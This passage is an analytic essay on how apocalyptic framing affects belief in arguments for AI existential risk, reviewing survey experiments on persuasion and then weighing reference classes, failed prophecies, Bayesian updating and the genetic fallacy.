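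Human-sounding language made little difference. When the results for both technologies were combined, the evidence favored no effect on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. This is the cleanest test of wording in the research on AI warnings, because readers were randomly assigned to versions that contained the same facts. Hou and colleagues suggest that readers may be more sensitive to a text's substance than to its language. That comparison is slightly biased against finding an effect of language, since the edits were mild and the Doomsday packet differed from the neutral ones in facts, stance and tone. For example, one version said "how they think" where the other said "the mechanisms behind them", a much smaller difference than there would be between a preacher's and an engineer's version of the AI argument.

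Research on political persuasion suggests the same. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot gave people arguments against their views and changed only the style of presentation. Participants moved about 2.5 to 4 percentage points toward the opposing side, whatever the style. None of the styles the article describes was apocalyptic, so the result is only a reason to expect that content matters a good deal.

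### The same danger told with fear or with hope

The closest thing to a test of apocalyptic tone is a survey experiment with 1,200 Americans, reported in Johanna's Oxford master's dissertation, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). The experiment randomly assigned participants to a control group or to one of three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by getting out of control. The fear version covered only the dangers, the hope version emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed version began with fear and ended with hope.

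The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. On a seven-point scale, 9 percent of those who read the fear article gave existential risk from AI the highest rating, compared with 2 percent of the control group. The share who gave it the lowest rating was a third of the control group's. But readers also found the fear article less credible. Johanna's analysis suggests that fearful feelings raised perceived risk while the loss of credibility limited the increase. If that is right, the same text can both inflate readers' sense of the risk and lead them to dismiss it, and the average shows only which effect was larger.

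Some of the difference between the articles is certainly due to content. A reader who learns that people are making progress on a danger has a good reason to worry less about it, so the hopeful group may have been responding to evidence. The experiment also used only one article for each tone, so other features of the fear article could have affected its readers. The evidence that fear and credibility explain the difference is weaker still, because the experiment randomly assigned which article people read but not how much fear they felt. People who already thought AI dangerous may have felt more fear while reading. Johanna asks readers to interpret the results with caution because the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

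Which message wins the most support for action is a separate question that researchers have also tested. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), for example, existential risk was the weakest theme among 1,063 respondents.

### An evening at Harvard

People rarely encounter the argument about AI catastrophe as a set of headlines. On March 11, 2026, for example, about 180 people attended a public lecture at Harvard where Nate Soares summarized his and Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at the university, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that systems trained on human writing may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

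In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) analyzed the answers of the 89 people who completed an anonymous survey before and after a public event. The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but this makes the change look bigger than it was, because participants chose among seven ranges and the median could move only from the middle of one range to the middle of another. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 people stayed in the same range.

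The shifts differed sharply with how much people said they had already heard or read about the subject. (The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing.)

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
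| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

Good reasoning alone could produce this pattern, because newcomers had the most to learn. A gripping story could too, if it works best on people who have never heard it. Kestin and Soares favor the first explanation, partly because people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident in them. But people won over by a speaker's skill would probably become more confident too.

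Another result gives some support to the less flattering explanation. Before the event, attendees who knew more and attendees who knew less gave similar estimates. Afterward, those who knew less gave higher ones. If the more knowledgeable attendees are a fair guide to what the arguments support, the others' estimates were too high. But the more knowledgeable attendees may have made up their minds long ago, and the less knowledgeable group had only 15 people. The fall among experts is even weaker evidence, because it comes from two people out of ten.

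People who attend a talk on a book with that title are also likely to be worried about its subject already. Before the talk, 93 percent of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 national poll. Some attendees may have given higher numbers afterward because they felt this was expected of them. One of the two researchers gave the talk, and the study had no control group that answered the survey twice without hearing it.

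An earlier study also had no comparison group. Alexia Georgiadis surveyed 500 Americans and Dutch people before and after they read an article or watched a video about AI and extinction. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. Videos, including one billed as Elon Musk's "last warning", had a larger effect than articles. Some of the rise may be politeness, because people who are asked the same question again after an alarming video can easily guess which answer the researcher expects.

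People who have already argued about AI at length are much harder to persuade. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It brought together specialists in extinction risks and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events over short periods. Participants had cash incentives to explain their forecasts well and persuade one another. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months neither group had materially changed the other's views.

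Ezra Karger said in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*) that the AI specialists' estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6 to 3 percent, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5 to 0.38 percent. The specialists' final estimate was still about eight times as high as the superforecasters'. Karger and colleagues suspect that both groups were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought. Experienced people may also have heard most of the arguments before and had little reason to revise their estimates because of them again.

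### Can people tell good arguments from bad ones?

People can grow more worried after a good argument or a bad one, so a rise in worry is weak evidence about their judgment. The research group AI Impacts took a more useful approach when it polled about 570 Americans in 2024, most of them in one round of 500. According to *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, participants first estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or a substantial loss of human power. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

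One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. It had the same introduction as the rest, which promised an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling. This looks at first like a severe loss of the ability to tell good arguments from bad, and AI Impacts took it as a reason to be less hopeful that the public can recognize a real argument.

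The wording of the rating question may partly explain the decoy's rating. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* pointed out that the decoy is a pretty good argument that AI will contribute to music, so a reader could reasonably rate it highly. The second probability estimate is a better test, because someone who sees that music has nothing to do with extinction has no reason to change their estimate. By that measure the decoy ranked third from the bottom. Several arguments that AI Impacts considered poor also ranked near the bottom, which suggests that participants could tell weak arguments from stronger ones to some extent.

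The evidence for this is thin, however. About 45 people in the main round read each argument, if the groups were roughly equal in size. Overall, 20 percent of participants raised their estimates, 15 percent lowered them, and the average rise for the real arguments was 1.3 points. For a typical argument, perhaps nine people raised their estimates and seven lowered them, so a few different answers could reorder the whole ranking. Some answers also made little sense. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their estimate of the probability of catastrophe from 26 percent to zero.

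The argument from expert opinion raised participants' estimates the least, although people who warn about AI often cite experts. A commenter noticed that the text gave 5 percent as an example of what experts believe. Participants' initial estimates had a median of 11 percent and an average of 24 percent, so many would have had to lower theirs to agree with the experts. Doing so would be a sensible response, even though a researcher who expected every warning to increase worry would call the argument a failure.

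Counterarguments had the largest effect. In the first round, which listed objections under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. When AI Impacts removed the objections in later rounds, estimates rose on average. The size of this reversal is uncertain because the first round was very small and the rounds used different people. But it shows how much a study's result can depend on what people read alongside an argument. The same argument might raise belief in a sermon that omits objections and lower it in an encyclopedia article that includes them.

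Good objections should lower belief, so the reversal alone doesn't show poor judgment. It would be a problem if people took the presence of a list of objections as a sign that the argument was weak. One reader of the poll found the result embarrassing for our species and proposed adding a reply to each objection. If estimates then rose again, people might be favoring whoever speaks last. Comparing strong objections with weak ones would be more informative, because only people who weigh the objections would respond differently to the two.

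### What experts know and what they fear

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). Field randomly assigned each person one of four readings: a summary of the risks by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid story of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *Wired* article about AI that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the differences between them were too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people got far enough in the survey to be useful for this comparison, about 22 per reading, so the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

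In a written comment on what was most implausible about the reading, one expert complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another thought that its extrapolations smelled of Ray Kurzweil's books. The word "usual" suggests that the first expert was judging the text by its genre. The second also objected to the content, arguing that matching the number of neurons in a brain wouldn't guarantee human-level intelligence. Experts may often judge genre and content at once, and a survey that records only their level of agreement can't separate the two.

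Field also asked how well the experts knew certain ideas from AI safety research. Sixty-three percent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind the fourth premise of the AI argument. The less familiar experts were with the idea, the more they tended to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in their answers. The gap was larger for the statement that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Fifteen percent of those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than ourselves) agreed, compared with 41 percent of the others.

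Field suggests that some experts are skeptical because they don't know the research, rather than because they reject its premises. That would be the kind of dismissal that genre encourages, since an expert who has never heard of the fourth premise has rejected the argument without considering it. But people who fear an AI catastrophe also have more reason to read about it, so their concern could explain their familiarity with the research. Roughly a tenth of the sample were AI safety researchers, most of them recruited through the fellowship where Field did the study. They know the vocabulary and worry about the risk as part of their jobs, so they may account for much of the correlation. Only about 10 percent of the people Field emailed responded. At Harvard, familiarity was not significantly correlated with people's estimates before the talk, so the link may not exist outside groups like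 Field's.

### Five percent or one in 15 million

Several of these studies measure changes in people's probability estimates, but public surveys that accompanied the forecasting tournament suggest that many people don't have an estimate in mind beforehand. When Karger's team asked several hundred people for the probability of human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 5 percent, and for extinction caused by AI it was 2 percent. Both figures were so close to those of the tournament's specialists and superforecasters that Karger wondered at first what the team had learned by asking the professionals.

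The team then went back to the same people, showed them a list of eight or ten events with their true probabilities, and asked for answers as odds of "1 in X". Some of the listed probabilities were very low, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike. The median estimate was 1 in 15 million for human extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The median estimate of total extinction risk had fallen by a factor of 750,000, although nobody had told participants anything new about AI or any other cause of extinction.

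The second number isn't necessarily what people really believe. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may write 1 or 2 percent because those are the smallest whole percentages above zero. Given a list that includes events with odds of one in several million, the same person may pick something at the bottom of it. When Karger's team removed the rarest events from the list, several participants chose the lowest number that remained. The surveys also changed both the examples and the use of odds at once, so it's unclear which mattered more.

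Many people who give a probability that AI will cause human extinction may be expressing a mood more than an estimate. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when a journalist on a podcast asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, for this probability, she wanted to be optimistic and said, in Karger's paraphrase, "maybe like 15%". Georgiadis's participants gave an average of 13.5 percent before they saw any warning. But when the Existential Risk Observatory asked people to list the three most likely causes of human extinction within a century, more than 90 percent left AI out, according to a reply posted under its summary of the study.

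Smaller changes in format also affect people's answers. AI Impacts found that people gave lower probabilities when they chose from buttons than when they typed a number or moved a slider, perhaps because the buttons included ranges below 1 percent and from 1 to 5 percent. People with a slider also changed their answers more often, in both directions. Some of these changes were probably accidental, because it is hard to set a slider to the same spot twice.

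Researchers can still compare two framings if everyone answers on the same scale, since the scale then affects both groups. But they can't tell how much of the resulting belief is excessive. Suppose a warning moves people from 13 to 20 percent when they answer in percentages, and from 1 in 15 million to 1 in 10 million when they answer in odds. Both are increases of about half, but the first looks like serious alarm and the second like little concern. Researchers would need to know which number people would act on before they could call either increase excessive.

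### Dietterich's objection

Nobody had tried the odds question on the tournament's specialists when Karger gave the interview. The specialists presumably have firmer views than the public, but experts' answers also vary with wording. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers expected AI to match humans at all tasks by 2047 (the median date), but not to be able to automate all human labor until 2116.

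Newspapers widely repeated one result of the same AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers, a median probability of 5 percent that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some asked researchers to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task, which not every researcher expects. Dietterich thought almost any answers to such questions could support alarming conclusions.

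A survey can fairly ask what would happen if such a machine existed. Someone who gives catastrophe a 10 percent chance in that case, and gives the machine a 50 percent chance of ever existing, believes in a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by that route. The result becomes misleading if a reporter quotes the 10 percent without the condition. But the question behind the famous 5 percent figure, as Kestin and Soares quote it, asks only about "future AI advances" and doesn't assume that the machine exists. This part of Dietterich's objection therefore doesn't apply directly to that figure, though the other questions may have made respondents more pessimistic.

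His wider complaint is that the survey asked how much to worry when a careful analysis of the risks was needed. The public surveys support this complaint, since they show that people will give a probability of extinction whether or not they have worked one out. They don't show that the researchers' 5 percent is too high, because an answer given without much thought can be too high or too low. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, objected that the survey never said how AI would cause extinction. Adding a mechanism would make the question clearer, but it could also raise the answers, because people tend to find a detailed story more probable than a vague one.

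Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, told Scientific American that it is important to know whether AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that they should be surveyed about it at least once. The survey does show that many researchers are unwilling to call the danger zero, which is evidence against the view that only cranks take it seriously. But the 5 percent figure deserves little weight as a measurement of the danger.

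### The missing comparison

No published experiment on AI warnings seems to have varied apocalyptic framing and argument quality independently.

| Study | Compared with | Same content in different tones? | Better and worse arguments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | No headlines, or other headlines | No | No |
| Hou and colleagues, Doomsday packet | Readers' own earlier answers | No | No |
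| Hou and colleagues, human-sounding wording | Plainer wording | Yes, but not an apocalyptic tone | No |
| Johanna | A control group, and other tones | Partly | No |
| Kestin and Soares | Attendees' own earlier answers | No | No |
| AI Impacts | A text about music | No | Roughly |
| Field | A *Wired* article | No | Not deliberately |

Johanna's experiment varied tone and the AI Impacts poll varied the arguments, but neither varied both. In Johanna's experiment, a frightening version of one case for AI risk raised perceived risk. Because it tested only one case, we can't tell whether fear strengthens all arguments about equally or helps weak ones most, which would make people worse at telling weak arguments from strong ones. The AI Impacts poll found faint signs that people can rank arguments, but it presented them all in the sober style of a reference work. Nobody knows whether its text about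 music would still have finished near the bottom if it had warned that humans would stop making music.

Combining the two studies wouldn't solve the problem, because they used different arguments and questions. Claims that doom-laden language impairs people's judgment about AI, or that it alerts them to a real danger, will go beyond the evidence until someone presents strong and weak arguments in both tones to comparable groups. All of these studies also measured people's views within minutes or hours of a single exposure. Someone who has heard such warnings for years might respond differently, either because fear builds with repetition or because it wears off.

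## Is resemblance to failed prophecies evidence against an argument?

Someone who knows only that an argument predicts the end of the world has good reason to doubt it, because people have predicted the end hundreds of times and it has never come. The resemblance is much weaker evidence for someone who can check the premises. Critics who use it against the AI argument can also easily count it twice. Experiments on listeners can't settle how much weight the resemblance deserves, because they measure what people believe, not what they should believe.

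### The charge of a cult

The bluntest accusation comes from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that concern about AI risk had turned into a cult with "all the hallmarks of a millenarian apocalypse cult". He quoted an encyclopedia's definition of millenarianism and added AI equivalents in brackets. The coming transformation of society became the arrival of AI, and the dramatic events that alone could change the world became bans on AI and airstrikes on data centers. The purified world that follows the disaster became one where AI is banned and believers are at least "acknowledged to have been correct all along".

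The last of these fits poorly, since a ban would leave the world much as it is and being proved right would not make it a paradise. Andreessen's own forecast fits this part better. He expects AI to give every child an "infinitely patient" tutor and to help cure all diseases. He thinks the result would be "a material utopia" if AI ever replaced all existing human labor. So if resemblance to millenarian belief is evidence against a forecast, it is also evidence against his.

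Andreessen concedes that a moral panic can grow out of a legitimate concern, and he makes two objections that don't depend on any resemblance to failed prophecies. The first is that AI isn't alive and therefore can't want anything, including our deaths. But the fourth premise of the AI argument requires only a system that reliably steers toward some outcome, as a chess program steers toward checkmate without wanting to win in any human sense. The second is that people who warn of extinction offer no testable hypothesis. This is fair for extinction itself, which nobody could observe and then report, but less fair for the premises, because researchers can measure whether AI systems are getting better at research and whether training gives them the intended goals.

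The critic Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he still complained that calling people cultists doesn't answer whether it will. Andreessen also questioned the motives of people who earn a living by warning about AI. But AI is central to many of the start-ups he invests in, as Guzman (2023) notes in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'*, so his own interests favor the opposite view. Such motives are a reason to check what either side says, but they are poor evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

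Briggs (2022) made a milder case in *The AI messiah*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to work out how to do the most good. In the discussion under the post, Briggs described the relevant claims as predictions that "a god-like creature is coming, possibly quite soon", and that people will get heaven on earth if they prepare correctly and perish if they don't. Briggs thinks such claims are rarely correct and treats this as a natural starting position, which more detailed evidence can change. Briggs's argument is more defensible than Andreessen's charge because it only proposes where listeners should start.

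Other critics believe some dire warnings, such as those of climate scientists, because the scientists have a good record. Of 17 projections of global warming published from 1970 onward, 10 were consistent with the warming that followed. AI researchers did much worse for decades. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1973 a review for Britain's Science Research Council found widespread disappointment with the field's progress. These critics group AI warnings with religious prophecies because neither has a record of success.

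This is a better argument than the charge of a cult, but it depends little on resemblance. Climate warnings can sound apocalyptic too, and these critics accept them because of the scientists' methods and past accuracy. The two track records are also hard to compare. Climate models have succeeded at predicting temperatures, which is very different from predicting the collapse of societies, and more recent forecasts of AI's abilities have tended to be too cautious. A program beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, about a decade earlier than many experts had expected. A good theory can also deserve some belief before it has any record. Svante Arrhenius had no successful climate forecasts behind him in 1896, but he used a physical mechanism to calculate that more carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet.

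### Coffee and other false alarms

A popular version of the argument is that rulers once feared coffeehouses would breed revolution and coffee turned out to be fine, so people should relax about AI. Critics call this the "coffeepocalypse" argument. They answer that one false alarm shows only that false alarms happen, which people already knew, and that people have also worried too little about some dangers, such as tobacco and leaded gasoline.

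How much an example proves depends on how someone found it. Someone who picks one of 100 past warnings about new technologies at random and gets a false alarm has learned a little about how many were wrong, but someone who searches all 100 for a false alarm will find one even if the other 99 were right. Jacobs had a similar complaint about the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old technology scares that Andreessen recommends. He asked where it listed the people who had correctly predicted bad outcomes.

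People who warn about AI make the same mistake. They often retell how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms in 1933, and how Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within a day. The story is a good reply to anyone who is certain superintelligence is impossible, but it is hardly evidence that superintelligence is likely, because experts have also dismissed things that really were impossible, such as perpetual motion machines.

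Coffee isn't even a clear case of a false alarm. On July 12, 1789, the journalist Camille Desmoulins called Parisians to arms outside the Café de Foy, and two days later a crowd stormed the Bastille. The rulers who distrusted coffeehouses had a point, although most people today are glad that the revolutionaries had somewhere to meet. Some warnings are remembered as failures because later generations came to like what they predicted. Nobody would come to like extinction, so we learn little about the AI argument from warnings wrongly counted as failures, except that lists of past scares need careful reading.

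### Choosing the reference class

A commenter on *The AI messiah* asked Briggs which reference class the post was using, and offered three warnings that must have sounded incredible. In 1942, a physicist says that atomic weapons are coming, in perhaps 10 years or perhaps 100, and that humanity could go extinct. In January 2020, a doctor says that a new disease could kill millions unless the authorities lock down a province. In 1519, a scout tells the Aztecs that strangers have landed in giant boats, and some priests suggest that a god has returned. The priests have often wrongly predicted that the sun would not rise, so it would seem sensible for the ruler to ignore the whole report. The Aztec case resembles the AI argument in one important way, because a small group with better technology helped destroy a much larger society.

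The commenter chose these cases as selectively as others chose the example of coffee. The doctor's warning represents "the beginning of any pandemic in history", which excludes outbreaks that never became pandemics. A fairer comparison would include every outbreak that alarmed doctors, such as the swine flu of 1976, when the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. The physicist's warning was only half right, since the weapons were built but humanity has survived.

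Another commenter could think of many terrible arrivals in history but hardly any that resembled the heaven on earth in Briggs's definition. This is a good reason to separate predictions of disaster from predictions of paradise. Paradise may have a much lower base rate, in which case averaging the two would make us underrate warnings and overrate promises.

The table compares five classes that people might use for the AI argument.

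| Reference class | What it shares with the AI argument | What it leaves out | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious prophecies of the end | Imminence and total change | The evidence for the premises | No successes |
| Scares about new technologies | A new machine and a worried public | Whether the machine could act by itself | Mixed, but collections favor false alarms |
| Early forecasts of humanlike AI | The subject | Decades of later progress | Mostly much too early |
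| Scientists' warnings about weapons and diseases | Knowledge of a mechanism | How unusual extinction would be | Mixed |
| Encounters with better-armed outsiders | A large gap in ability | The outsiders already existed and wanted land | Often disastrous |

There is no formula for choosing the right reference class, but some choices are better than others. An insurer estimating risk groups drivers by age and mileage, not by the first letter of their names, because age and mileage affect how likely they are to crash. Similarly, a listener can group arguments by features that affect whether their conclusions are likely to be true. William Miller's date for the Second Coming failed because he derived it from numbers in scripture, which don't encode the future. An argument that starts from measurements of AI systems doesn't have that fault, though it may have others.

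Genre is still a useful clue when a listener knows nothing else, because apocalyptic claims often come from bad methods. Once the listener knows which method someone used, genre is mostly redundant. The commenter who proposed the three warnings called this exchange of analogies "base-rate tennis" and thought it should change people's views much less than studying the details would.

### What 200 failed dates can show

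Thelot cites an online list of more than 200 predictions of the end of the world, none of which seems to have come true. These failures don't rule out the next prediction. A standard rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates its chance by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. With 200 failures, that gives 1 in 202, or about half a percent.

But the list doesn't contain 200 independent tests. The Puritan minister Cotton Mather supplied three of the dates, and Herbert Armstrong, the founder of an American church, supplied four. Most of the predictions rely on the Bible. If one method fails 150 times, that is very strong evidence against the method but only weak evidence against a prediction reached by another method.

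The record also could not include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to add it. This is observer selection, which occurs when the evidence people can see depends on their being alive to see it. If someone predicted extinction on each of 1,000 inhabited planets, and the prediction came true on 900 of them, historians on the other 100 would all report that such predictions had always failed.

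This explains away less of the record than it may seem to. Most prophets on the list predicted something that would have left witnesses, so those failures count in full. The Millerites expected to see Christ return in 1844, and Dorothy Martin expected to survive her predicted flood aboard a flying saucer.

Even for extinction, philosophers disagree about how much observer selection matters. They often discuss a prisoner who survives a firing squad because all the marksmen miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but can still reasonably suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, humanity's long survival may be evidence that the dangers it has faced were not very great, but it is much weaker evidence about machines that did not exist then.

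Some warnings look false because people acted on them. In 1974 two chemists warned that the gases in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and the layer is slowly recovering. The "millennium bug", a fault that made many computers unable to handle the year 2000, is harder to judge. Companies spent heavily on repairs and little went wrong, but places that had spent much less also had few problems. The warnings probably described the fault correctly but exaggerated the damage.

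Believers can abuse the excuse that a predicted disaster was averted, as Martin's Christmas message did to explain why the flood never came. The only evidence for that reprieve was a message that Martin herself wrote down, whereas scientists could measure both the damage to the ozone layer and its recovery. If governments halted AI development and no catastrophe followed, people who had wanted the halt would say that it worked, and their critics would call the warning another failed prophecy. To decide between them, researchers would need evidence about what the unbuilt systems would have done.

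### Counting the resemblance once

Suppose that a listener accepts the list anyway and starts with a credence of 1 in 200, or odds of 1 to 199. The listener then studies the AI argument and decides that evidence this good is 50 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. (Both numbers are only illustrations.) The odds rise to 50 to 199, and the new credence is

50 / (50 + 199) ≈ 0.20.

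Suppose a critic objects that 20 percent is too high for something that sounds like a doomsday prophecy, and divides the likelihood ratio by 5. This counts the resemblance twice, because the listener already started at 1 in 200 on the grounds that the argument sounded like a doomsday prophecy. The division lowers the odds to 10 to 199, and the credence to about 5 percent.

Whole numbers make the critic's assumption easier to see. Suppose there are 200 claims of approaching doom, of which 1 is true and 199 are false, and the true one has evidence as good as the AI argument's. A likelihood ratio of 50 means that 2 percent of the false claims, or about 4, have equally good evidence. The listener is therefore looking at one of about 5 well-supported claims, of which 1 is true. For the critic's 5 percent to be right, about 20 of the false claims would have to be that well supported. The critic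 could try to show this by identifying them among the old prophecies. Miller's calculation would be an early candidate, but it would fail once someone questioned its starting point.

A second discount is legitimate when it corrects a different mistake. A listener may suspect that a gripping story made the evidence look stronger than it was, and that a calmer listener would have chosen a ratio of 10. In that case 5 percent is the right answer. But the suspicion needs its own support, such as signs that the listener was too frightened to notice obvious gaps in the argument. The correction could also go the other way, because a listener who finds preachers ridiculous may have underrated the evidence and should raise the ratio.

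The choice of reference class can matter even more than the second discount.

| Starting credence | After evidence with a ratio of 50 | After a further discount by a factor of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 85% | 53% |
| 1 in 200 | 20% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Two people who agree completely about the evidence can reach probabilities of 85 percent and half a percent if one starts from the track record of scientists' warnings and the other from that of prophets. They won't find out why they disagree if they argue only about the evidence.

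### Listeners who can't check the argument

A person buying a used car may start with the model's reputation, but once a good mechanic has examined the engine, the reputation adds very little. Statisticians say that the inspection "screens off" the reputation. Similarly, someone who understands how developers train AI systems can judge whether any known method reliably gives a system the intended goals, and that judgment should not depend on whether the argument comes from an engineer or a preacher.

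Most listeners lack the expertise to check the arguments themselves. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a radical revision of ancient history. The book seemed obviously correct to him, then so did the rebuttals, and then so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other crackpots, who were nearly as persuasive and contradicted one another. Since they couldn't all be right, he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to trust the professors.

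Alexander defends this as correct Bayesian reasoning. If false arguments sound just as convincing to someone as true ones, the likelihood ratio of a convincing argument is 1, and hearing one should not change their beliefs. A listener who starts at 1 in 200 (0.5 percent) and cannot judge the AI argument at all should stay there. A listener with a little ability, whose ratio is 3, should rise to about 1.5 percent. For such people, the argument's genre remains important even after they have read it in full, because reading it gives them little evidence about whether it is true.

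Many members of the public may have a little of this ability, since irrelevant text about music barely changed estimates in the AI Impacts poll.

Learned helplessness gives the skeptics only limited support. A listener who can't judge arguments for AI risk probably can't judge arguments against it either, and should give Andreessen's reassurance no more weight than the warnings. Alexander's remedy is to defer to experts, which settled the matter with Velikovsky because historians and archaeologists overwhelmingly rejected him. AI researchers disagree about extinction, and their median estimate in the survey that Dietterich criticized was 5 percent. That figure may be a poor measurement of the danger, but it isn't the near-unanimous rejection that Velikovsky met.

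Alexander is glad that some people never learn this kind of helplessness, because only they can discover that a basic belief is wrong and persuade others to consider it. A commenter on *The AI messiah* used this idea to defend a career in AI safety. The commenter argued that people who always distrusted their own reasoning would have to divide their belief among the world's religions, giving about 31 percent to Christianity and 25 percent to Islam. The commenter trusts the AI safety community because its members think for a long time, encourage skepticism and invite criticism of their conclusions. These are good habits, but Miller invited criticism too. The community's forecasting record would be better evidence of its judgment if outsiders scored it.

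### When the origin of a belief matters

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim only by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. A daydream is a poor source of chemistry, but other chemists could test the structure, and it explained what they observed. Religious origins would be no better a reason to reject the AI argument than the daydream was to reject the ring structure.

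But the origin of a belief is sometimes a good reason to give it up. *When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”* sets out the usual form of such an argument. If we learn that some process would have made us hold a belief whether or not it was true, we should abandon the belief. In the paper's example, a person who thinks sunlight is extremely dangerous learns that they have a virus that makes people think so. This person should stop relying on the belief but shouldn't conclude that sunlight is safe, because the virus provides no information about sunlight. After a successful debunking, people should believe whatever the remaining evidence supports.

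Ordinary influences are rarely as clear as the virus. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. Cohen later noticed that Oxford students then tended to accept the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while Harvard students tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen worried that he accepted the distinction only because he had gone to Oxford, which was no reason to think it sound.

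Roger White argues that a discovery like Cohen's is troubling only because of something else it reveals, such as disagreement among equally capable people. Someone might realize, for example, that they fear AI mainly because their friends do. On White's view, this person has reason for doubt if other well-informed people have looked at the same evidence and reached a different conclusion, but not merely because of the friends' influence. The forecasting tournament showed that many have. This reason for doubt has nothing to do with the apocalypse, and it applies equally to a skeptic whose friends are all skeptics.

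Vavova thinks that disagreement is only one of several ways to learn that one may be wrong. She imagines an experiment in which people read data about pet therapy and find it convincing. Afterward they learn that hidden images in a video had biased half of them toward that conclusion. Each participant now has a 50 percent chance of having misread the data and should become less confident, even if nobody disagrees. A participant can't justify staying confident by reasoning, "Pet therapy works, and I believe that it does, so I must have been in the lucky half." Vavova therefore holds that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good grounds, independent of the belief itself, for suspecting a mistake, and that the mere possibility of a mistake isn't enough.

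This gives a fair way to judge the remark that someone "only believes in AI risk because they want an apocalypse". If the speaker's only evidence is the resemblance, the remark is an example of the genetic fallacy. It becomes a serious objection if the speaker can show that a taste for apocalypse distorts how people read this kind of evidence, and that the person in question probably has that taste. Even then, it may justify only a partial reduction in credence. If the listener who reached 20 percent learns there is an even chance that the story's appeal made their reading of the evidence worthless, half the weight goes to 20 percent and half to the original 0.5 percent, so their credence falls to about 10 percent.

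The forum commenter who trusts the AI safety community says it looks better than most millenarians "from the inside" and resists calls to judge it from the outside. Vavova's principle makes this position hard to defend, because most millenarians presumably thought well of their own movements too. The same commenter has the impression that former religious fundamentalists are unusually common among senior effective altruists. If a survey confirmed this, it would be a reason to look for a shared habit of mind, but someone would still have to show that the habit leads to mistakes about AI.

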